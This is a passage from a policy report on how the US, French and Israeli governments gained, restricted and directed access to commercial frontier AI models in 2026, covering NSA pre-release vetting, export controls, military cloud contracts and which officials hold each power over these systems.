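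Trump rejected an early version of the order in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. That version would have given the government 90 days with each model, and the order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30. His adviser David Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

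The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four steps:

1. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold that marks a model as dangerous enough for special treatment.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
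3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else outside the company.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", which get the model next, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports usually described them as a period before public release. The public also has to wait for the partners' early access to end, and the order sets no limit on how long that may take.

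Trump issued the order under his general authority as president and cited no statute that lets the government hold back a model. Developers may decline to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval. But they cannot opt out of the second step, the NSA's labelling decision. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA makes this decision using a classified test that companies cannot see or contest. The order attaches no penalty to the label, so its practical effect depends on what else the government does to a company that declines to take part.

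The ban on licensing is also narrow, because it establishes only that this section of the order creates no licensing power. Officials can still use powers they already have under other laws.

The order leaves agencies and developers to work out how a model may be used during the 30 days, and does not limit agencies to testing. In a related directive the same month, the White House told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA therefore has reason to want a new model early both to judge how dangerous it is and to use it.

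### The Commerce Department order

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The company kept the stronger Mythos 5 for selected users. Fable belongs to the same class as Mythos but has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Within days, the Commerce Department cited national security, imposed export controls on both models and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

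The decision also affected the NSA. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) reports that some of the agency's analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose access to Mythos 5. One of the article's two anonymous sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which test the security of internal networks by trying to break in, had been using Mythos under Project Glasswing and no longer had authority to do so.

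The NSA lost access in June because of another part of the administration, whereas Pentagon officials had warned in their dispute with Anthropic that the company might cut the military off during an operation. The episode suggests that these teams did not have Mythos on the same terms as Claude Gov, which the agencies could keep running without Anthropic. They may have depended on a service that the company ran, or had a working copy that they no longer had permission to use.

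On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", but Fable 5, the safer model, stayed offline. That makes some sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign users, since Anthropic knew who was using Mythos, while anyone could sign up for Fable. But many security experts doubted that Fable was dangerous enough to justify the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, said almost nobody in the industry believed there was "any factual basis for this action", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

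By late August the administration had lifted the restrictions that had interrupted the NSA's access. Fable is also back on the market, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI announced that it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. About 20 customers could use it at first, and OpenAI did not name them.

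Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that list. AsiaOne and Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, reported that only customers approved by the administration would get the model. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, mentions "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing a list of names gives officials a chance to object, but it is not quite the same as asking them to approve each one.

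The think tank argues that the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic two weeks earlier had shown companies that "voluntary" measures were not really optional. The timing supports this, because the government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two products. But OpenAI gave its own reason for caution. It said a phased release was justified because Sol might have unforeseen abilities in combination with other tools, even though the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's own threshold for serious risk.

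OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, after a delay that the government had helped to cause. Federal customers of OpenAI's approved business service got the model in August, so ordinary civil servants had to wait longer than the public.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

At first the companies chose who got their restricted models. Anthropic selected the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In July CNBC reported that the administration was taking over these decisions through a new programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises CNBC's report as saying that the companies' partner lists now needed government approval. The White House replied that taking part was voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed.

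If CNBC's sources are right, Gold Eagle goes further than the June order. The order describes companies and officials choosing partners together, while Quartz (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a central body with authority to decide which partners get new models. Quartz also calls it a clearinghouse, and the order did create a cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury. But the order told that clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and gave it no say over who could use a model.

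On 4 August the White House presented its finished vetting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or which companies are trusted partners. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that the confusion continued.

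A bank or software company with early access can repair its systems before competitors know what to look for. A government that approves the partner list is therefore picking winners for at least a few weeks, although the White House said in a fact sheet when Trump signed the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were making these choices company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

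Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Details of the tests might help someone build a better hacking tool, and spies could use a list of partners to work out where to look for a copy of the model or a password to it. It is less clear why companies cannot be told how to apply or what standard they have to meet.

The public may also have lost a source of independent information about what the models can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has reportedly been told to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd asked about the reported instruction in a June letter, which his office published as *CAISI Letter* (2026).

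### The rules in force and how far they are followed

The June order still contains the main published rules, and the unpublished August framework implements them. In September, leading companies added voluntary commitments in an accord with the White House.

| Measure | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Creates classified tests, early government access for up to 30 days, and trusted partners | The agencies; developers may decline to take part but cannot refuse the NSA's label |
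| National security directive, June | Tells agencies to get advanced models to staff quickly and from several suppliers | Intelligence and defence agencies |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Barred foreign nationals from using the models | Anthropic, until the administration lifted them |
| Vetting framework, August | Sets the terms of the reviews; unpublished | Companies that have agreed to it |

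None of the published rules lets the government block a release just because a model has failed its tests. Yet VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and he compares the system to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei names neither the models nor his sources, and "rejected" might mean anything from a firm order to a request that a company accepted. He calls the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking".

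The vetting has one large gap, which is open-weight models that anyone can download. The White House told developers in August that it would not cover them, on the same day that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was promoting American open-source AI around the world, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The programme therefore covers the models that are easiest to correct after release, since a company can withdraw a dangerous model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

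### The NSA as tester and customer

In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," and said the agency would use that access. He did not name the companies the NSA was talking to or the models it was using, or say whether any developer had already given the agency an unreleased system.

Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might send questions to a service that the developer controls, run its own copy inside a government network, or borrow a model for a security test. Only running its own copy would give the NSA the independence that agencies had with Claude Gov.

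Kosiba's remark also shows how many roles the NSA now has. It helps write the tests, and its director decides which models are covered. It is also a customer and breaks into foreign networks. An agency in that position could be tempted to label a model dangerous partly to have it to itself for a while. There is no evidence that the NSA has done so, and the order's 30-day limit reduces the benefit, but the tests are secret, so outsiders would find it very hard to notice.

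The administration still had a practical reason to choose the NSA, which VandeHei describes as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. A civilian body such as CAISI would be less tempted to exploit what it found, but it would need people who know how to attack a well-defended network, and many of them already work for the NSA.

Kosiba said that people would always "double-, triple-check" the models' output to make sure the NSA was complying with the law. He was promising checks by the agency's own staff and did not suggest that anyone outside the agency would do them.

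### How long the head start lasted

| Model | Earliest known restricted use | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | NSA, by 19 April | Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, on 9 June | At least seven weeks |
| Mythos 5 | Parts of the NSA, by 19 June | Fable 5, already offline by then | At least one further week with no public equivalent from Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers, 26 June | July | Between a few days and five weeks |
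| GPT-6 Astra | Trusted testers only, for its strongest hacking abilities, from September | OpenAI promised a broad release of the rest soon afterwards | Unknown |

The government's lead over the public was therefore weeks long in the cases that can be dated. The Mythos figures are minimums, because the NSA may have started using the model before reporters heard about it. For GPT-5.6, the gap is how long approved customers had the model before the public did. OpenAI told the government about the model's abilities before the launch, but there is no public evidence that any agency was using it by then.

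OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and planned to release the model widely while reserving its most powerful cyber functions for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It is harder to say when this kind of privileged access ends than it is with a delayed release, because the public nominally has the same model as the testers but lacks some of its abilities, possibly for a long time.

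The length of the gap matters only if the restricted model could do something that the public ones could not. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help, and the model reportedly discovered thousands that nobody had known about. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, reports that the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new method for digital signatures. They also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

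Independent evidence is more mixed. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public record in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting flaws, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Several other developers had models with similar abilities by August, sooner than a seven-month lead would suggest.

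The most dramatic claim about Mythos is unreliable. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". According to the official who spoke to The Economist's editor, Warner had misunderstood a remark about the red teams' tests of internal networks. Even the official's version suggests that the NSA found Mythos useful. But a test team that starts with permission to be inside a network has a much easier job than a foreign hacker, so we could not judge from its results how the model performs against an enemy.

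### The case for restriction and OpenAI's objection

The best argument for a delay is that repairs take longer than attacks. A hacker needs only one working flaw, while a hospital or power company has to learn of every serious flaw, wait for a repair and install it without interrupting service. If a new model can find thousands of flaws, a few weeks' notice lets software companies fix the worst of them first. Anthropic used this reasoning when it held Mythos back, before the government had asked any company to do so. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could change the threat from hackers within months.

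Jim Himes, a congressman from the opposition Democratic Party, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA "the most capable hacking tools", according to Defense One (2026). Support for the NSA's early access therefore extends beyond the administration. However, Himes's argument does not require the government to keep anyone else from using a model, because the NSA could have the best tools on the same day as the public.

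OpenAI accepted a temporary restriction on Sol, but said at launch that government control over access should not become "the long-term default". It presented the limited release as a step towards broad availability within weeks. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in selling its models quickly. But delays also harm security, because most defenders are not trusted partners. A small software company without access cannot use the new model to check its own code, and may be exposed if an attacker obtains a similar one.

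Attackers can also use open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which keep releasing more capable ones regardless of American delays. This favours short delays tied to particular repairs. After several months, rivals are likely to have caught up, and a restriction then mostly determines which American companies get the better tools.

### The request to pause cryptography research

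The government's involvement extended beyond finished models to the research that companies do with them. On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and to limit any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA had apparently made the request some weeks earlier. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story.

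Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in any reasonable time. A shortcut affects every product that uses the same mathematics, and replacing the method everywhere takes years. Both companies had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to VandeHei, they believed they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. He adds that Google had made similar progress to a lesser extent, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

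The Information reported that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions could break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". It is unclear whether he did this because of the NSA's request.

On 2 December the NSA advised operators of national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Eight large technology companies publicly supported the advice. Matthew Prince, who runs one of them, the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he could not yet give all the details.

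The warnings caused several days of alarm, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. On 5 December the companies and the administration tried to restore calm with coordinated statements, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe in *The world is not ending*. In the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies confirmed that each of their research teams had independently discovered flaws in encryption methods that the internet relies on. They said the flaws were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had reported the flaws promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

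The companies did not mention a pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they defended the research, in the present tense, as a way to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The statement reads more like a polite refusal of a general pause than an announcement of one, although the companies may have agreed to limits in private.

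The evidence that the government asked for a pause is fairly good. VandeHei independently reported on 6 December that the administration had asked for one, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports two days later, saying it was not slowing AI. This does not settle whether the government asked for a pause, because an agency could ask for one in a single field without slowing AI in general.

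Such a team would be much smaller than any other group in these cases. Dozens of organisations had Mythos and could learn what it was capable of. Here, a few researchers at two companies and the officials who work with them would know which common encryption methods were weak and how to attack them. The NSA would have competing interests because it protects American communications and reads foreign ones, and a secret weakness helps it read foreign communications for as long as other people keep using the weak methods. Its urgent public advice to replace those methods is evidence that it put protection first on this occasion.

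Outsiders still cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026), neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the mathematics behind them. Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that RSA-2048, which protects much of the web, was not compromised. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

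## French and Israeli military use of commercial AI

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that a small number of firms in the United States and China produce the most capable AI models. Armed forces elsewhere often have to depend on a foreign supplier or accept a weaker model. France's armed forces ministry has an agreement with the French developer Mistral to run its models on French infrastructure. Israel's military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and in September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of its services to an Israeli intelligence unit.

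### France's agreement with Mistral

In October 2024, France's Ministère des Armées (2024) announced that it was acquiring Europe's largest classified computing capacity for AI. Its defence AI agency, AMIAD, signed a first cooperation agreement with Mistral in March 2025. At the same event, the minister launched a programme to develop autonomous robots that operate in packs.

A three-year framework agreement followed in December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. Marchandon (2026) reported for Reuters, in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, that it covers the armed forces and the ministry's directorates and services. Several public bodies attached to the ministry may also use Mistral's models, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service.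 AMIAD oversees the agreement.

Mistral said its products would run on "France's own infrastructure". The ministry is therefore in much the same position as the agencies that ran Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not access after delivery. The ministry may have even more control, because a commercial cloud company hosted Claude for the Pentagon. But it is not public whether Mistral's staff can log in to maintain the software, or who keeps the records of users' queries.

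Mistral also said it would fine-tune models on defence data. If its engineers do this on the ministry's classified machines, France would avoid the obstacle the Pentagon faces in commercial data centres. It is unclear whether AMIAD's own engineers may retrain a model without Mistral.

France may not need Mistral's help to run one of its models. *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?* (Rakt, 2026) reports that Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, its most advanced model, in late October 2026. Anyone with enough computing power can now run a copy that neither Mistral nor a government can switch off. The ministry could also retrain such a copy, unless the licence forbids it. Because the weights are public, only what Mistral adds by training on defence data would be exclusive to France.

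French officials use the partnership to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run Pendragon, a robotics unit, according to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director, Alain Droniou. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics and embedded systems, meaning software that runs inside equipment. Mistral therefore seems willing to put its models on hardware in the field, which OpenAI says it does not do.

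No contractual limits on these uses appear to be public. Mistral may have negotiated some, or its general terms may apply, but Reuters' report of the announcement mentions no prohibited use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Mistral could object to an autonomous weapon that French law allows.

### OpenAI's models in Israel

Israel's military began buying GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, in August 2023. It bought the model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rather than from OpenAI, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, an investigation based partly on commercial records from Israel's defence ministry. OpenAI's terms prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Either that ban did not apply to Azure's customers or nobody enforced it. OpenAI said only that it had no partnership with Israel's military,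 which does not rule out the military using its models through Azure.

The Israeli military's use of AI rose steeply after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine found that by March 2024 the military's monthly use of Azure's AI services was 64 times what it had been just before the war. Translation accounted for about half of the total over the first year of the war and GPT-4 for about a quarter. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports a nearly 200-fold increase by the same month, based on internal Microsoft data. The two investigations may have counted different services or started from different weeks. Both increases are from a low base, and neither figure shows what tasks the military gave the models.

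The evidence about translation is better. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues, reporting for the Associated Press, that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls and messages it had gathered through mass surveillance. Analysts could then check the results against the military's own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The military said its analysts work with senior officers to examine targets independently.

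About a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems. The leaked records do not show whether GPT-4 ran on any of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Israel ever had a copy of the model that its supplier could not control.

### What Microsoft could and could not see

Microsoft first reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology in early 2025, after employees and the press raised concerns. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

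The company admitted that the review had large gaps. It cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices. It also could not see into Israel's government cloud, which Amazon and Google supply under Project Nimbus, a contract they won in 2021.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, had been using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, millions of them a day. The unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure "to bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls", according to sources quoted in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, although some of it may have belonged to other units.

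Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, which found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft and the lawyers worked from the company's financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the Guardian for its reporting. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that some of the newspaper's sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

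Unlike Anthropic with Claude Gov, Microsoft held the customer's data in its own data centres, but it had promised not to look at it. Its business records could show how much storage the ministry was using, but little about whether that storage held phone calls or satellite images. A supplier that runs the service can therefore miss a breach for years. OpenAI's detection programs for the Pentagon are meant to catch more.

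Some Microsoft employees worked closely enough with the Israeli military to know more about its use of the company's services than billing records showed. Between October 2023 and June 2024, Israel's defence ministry paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of Microsoft engineering support. An officer who had worked with Azure staff on a surveillance system before the war described them to +972 Magazine as "people who are already working with the unit".

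The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated how open its Israeli subsidiary had been about the ministry's use of its systems. The head of the subsidiary left in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Microsoft does not mention the departure in its final account, but it promises to look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. Secrecy rules may stop cleared employees from telling Microsoft what they learn, as with OpenAI's cleared staff.

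### The partial cut-off

On 25 September 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. He did not name the unit, which the Guardian identified as Unit 8200. He also did not name the services, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's models were among them. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

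Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's story, more than six weeks before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried the Guardian's report. An Israeli security official said the cut-off did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials had a motive to play down the loss, but the early move makes the official's claim believable. Stored recordings are easier to move than a model built into other software, as Claude was at the Pentagon.

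The cut-off was also narrow. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that Israel's military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions and that Microsoft would not say how it would keep the surveillance from moving to one of them. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee campaign against the contracts, called the decision an "unprecedented win" but said it affected "a small subset of services to only one unit". Microsoft still sells software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to the ministry.

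Even so, Microsoft enforced a broader rule than Anthropic or OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to accept. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians in any country. The surveillance limits that Anthropic and OpenAI sought protect only Americans, so an American agency that used Claude to analyse a foreign population's phone calls might not have broken Anthropic's rules.

Microsoft also made the kind of decisions that the Pentagon most objected to leaving with a supplier. In the weeks after the Hamas attack, it gave the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. The help was brief and outside the normal contract, and there is no public sign that the Israeli government complained about it.

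Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026 without changing the findings. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) reports that the company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and regular reviews of how it applies its policies. It has also opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. This may be the most useful measure, since the surveillance was exposed by people who knew about it, not through Microsoft's own records.

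### Who held each power

| Power | Mistral's models in France | OpenAI's models on Azure in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | The ministry's infrastructure holds the copies it uses; anyone can download Large 4 | Microsoft, for models it ran in its cloud; unknown for air-gapped systems |
| Shaping behaviour in training | Mistral, partly with French defence data | OpenAI, with no known military version |
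| Setting permitted uses | Not public | Microsoft, through its standard terms |
| Giving the model tasks | The ministry, its forces and attached bodies | Israeli military units |
| Seeing the logs | Probably the ministry | The military; Microsoft looked only at its own business records |
| Cutting off access | The ministry; Mistral could probably only withhold new versions | Microsoft, by disabling a subscription |

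The French column relies on announcements by Mistral and the ministry, while much of the Israeli column comes from leaks and a corporate inquiry. The French contract might contain limits that nobody has mentioned, or a right for Mistral to inspect how the ministry uses its models.

### What governments could do to the suppliers

The United States has already shown that it can cut off foreign users of American models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how government users in allied countries lost access, without warning or any remedy under their contracts, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Washington could presumably restrict OpenAI's models on Azure the same way, and Microsoft would have to comply regardless of its view of the customer. An order would work less well against a copy on an air-gapped server, because the government could forbid its use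 but would depend on the people running the server to obey.

Conversely, the United States might use its laws to stop a company from cutting off a foreign security agency. Berger suggests that lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions, though he warns that this could lead to hasty restrictions on companies. Such a rule would have let American officials weigh in on Microsoft's decision about Unit 8200.

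Server location also affects legal exposure. Microsoft stored some of the Israeli data in the Netherlands and Ireland, which Globes reported might expose the company to legal trouble in Europe. Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres inside Israel for Project Nimbus, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Israel's military has since moved much of its cloud work to those two companies, and the ministry reportedly wants a smaller contract with Microsoft from the end of 2026. The move protects the military from Dutch regulators but not from the US government, because Amazon and Google are American companies.

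The main known supplier of language models to France's ministry is Mistral, a French company, so the ministry doesn't have to go through a foreign government to get them. The French government is Mistral's customer and can also change the laws that apply to the company and the ministry. The remaining foreign dependence is on computing power. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to build and run frontier systems. They doubt that most countries can train models at the leaders' pace, and think control over where a model runs and what data it uses is a more realistic goal.

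A British agency that used an American model in the cloud would be exposed to the US government as Israel is, whereas China's armed forces can buy from Chinese developers. Both points follow from where the companies are based. The French and Israeli cases are not evidence of what British or Chinese contracts contain or who in those countries can direct the models.

Independence from Washington also removes a possible outside check. If France's ministry used a model for mass surveillance, no foreign government could switch it off, and Mistral might not know about it or have a right to object. Any restraint would have to come from French institutions or from the people doing the work. In Israel, people with inside knowledge went to the press, and Microsoft was able to act on what they revealed because the unit was still its customer.

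## How many officials could direct these systems

The public learned about Israel's archive of Palestinian phone calls because people who knew of it talked to reporters. AI could reduce the number of people an operation needs, which would leave fewer who could talk to reporters about it. No government in these cases has published how many officials can direct its models, so outsiders have to estimate the number from court records, contracts and officials' remarks.

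### Using a model and directing one

Users are easier to count than the officials who could direct these systems. GenAI.mil has well over a million users, and Maven, the targeting platform, has more than 100,000. Nearly all of them use a model to help with work that someone else assigned them.

Custom agents make it harder to separate using a model from directing one. When Google's tool for building them arrived on GenAI.mil, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected staff to make a handful. They made more than 40,000 in the first week and have since deployed over half a million, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google. Everyone who builds an agent directs a model in a small way, but someone whose agent fills in travel forms saves time without gaining power over anyone else.

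Directing a model matters for the concentration of power when the task is large, meaning that it would otherwise take dozens or hundreds of staff. A large task needs three things that an ordinary login does not provide:

- Computing capacity, which is scarce at the Pentagon.
- Access to data, such as intercepted messages or personnel files, which particular offices hold.
- Permission for agents to act through other software, which GenAI.mil did not offer in September.

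The number of officials who could direct these systems is the number who grant these three things, and the Pentagon has not said who they are. The GenAI.mil Task Force, which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office set up, has some influence. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that it is streamlining work for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. Such a team can shape how thousands of soldiers work with a model, although their commanders still decide what the work is.

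### Who sets the permitted uses

Only a few officials decide what the military may use a model for. Pete Hegseth set the "any lawful use" rule, and Emil Michael negotiated terms with the suppliers. The NSA director decides which unreleased models get special treatment, the commerce secretary can restrict access to a model, and President Trump can overrule all of them.

That makes about five senior officials, plus an undisclosed number of lawyers who advise them on what is lawful. The lawyers matter a great deal under an "any lawful use" clause, because a cautious opinion can rule out a use the contract would otherwise allow.

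The companies' side is small too. Dario Amodei spoke for Anthropic in the talks and Sam Altman for OpenAI, so few people set the limits even when the companies had more say.

### The cases compared

The table gives the deciding office for each of the six powers, as far as public evidence goes.

| Case | Holding the weights | Shaping behaviour in training | Setting permitted uses | Assigning large tasks | Seeing the logs | Cutting off access |
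|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | The Pentagon or its contractors | Anthropic | Anthropic and its customers, by contract | Agencies and contractors; office not public | Government side; office not public | The President and the Secretary of Defense |
| OpenAI on classified networks | OpenAI | OpenAI | The Secretary of Defense, within a few limits OpenAI negotiated | The Pentagon; office not public | OpenAI in part; Pentagon office not public | The Pentagon, or OpenAI after a breach |
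| Gemini and Grok on classified networks | Not public | Google and xAI; Google adjusts safeguards on request | The Secretary of Defense | The Pentagon; office not public | Not public | The Pentagon; suppliers' rights not public |
| GenAI.mil | Not public | Google, OpenAI and xAI | The Secretary of Defense | Not public | The Pentagon counts prompts; who may read them is not public | Officials under Michael |
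| Mythos at the NSA | Not public | Anthropic | Anthropic and the NSA, on unpublished terms | The NSA; office not public | Not public | The Commerce Department, as in June 2026 |
| Mistral in France | The ministry, for the copies it runs | Mistral | Not public | The ministry; office not public | Probably the ministry | The ministry |
| OpenAI on Azure in Israel | Microsoft; unclear for air-gapped systems | OpenAI | Microsoft | Military units; office not public | The military | Microsoft |

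Outsiders do not know which office can give a model a large task in any of the seven cases. Some secrecy is normal, since armed forces do not usually publish who runs an intelligence operation. But it prevents outsiders from counting the people who can assign such tasks, so a claim that "three officials" or "thousands of officers" could direct these systems is a guess.

The public knows most about permitted uses and cutting off access, because both led to public disputes. In three of the four Pentagon rows, Hegseth sets the permitted uses, so a single policy change by him or a successor could alter what the military may do with three companies' models at once, except where a contract sets different terms.

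### Five names on the exclusion of Anthropic

The most precise count available concerns the decision to cut off a supplier. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the papers behind the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under section 3252, the older of the two laws it used. Five officials account for the decision:

- Trump ordered every agency to stop using Claude.
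- Hegseth ordered the designation and then signed it.
- Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that contains the government's entire rationale.
- The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the Pentagon's chief information officer jointly recommended the designation.

Five is a minimum because lawyers and staff presumably also worked on the papers, though the record contains no separate assessment by any of them. The joint recommendation attributes the risk analysis to the chief information officer, but the attached analysis is Michael's.

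Under Pentagon rules, a sixth person, the under secretary for intelligence, should also have assessed the risk. Michael told the court that his own office had taken over supply chain risk assessments for AI after several reorganisations in 2025. Judge Rita Lin replied that he had not said the intelligence official was unavailable or that anyone had amended the rule. Requiring another official's judgement does little to slow a decision if a colleague can make that judgement instead.

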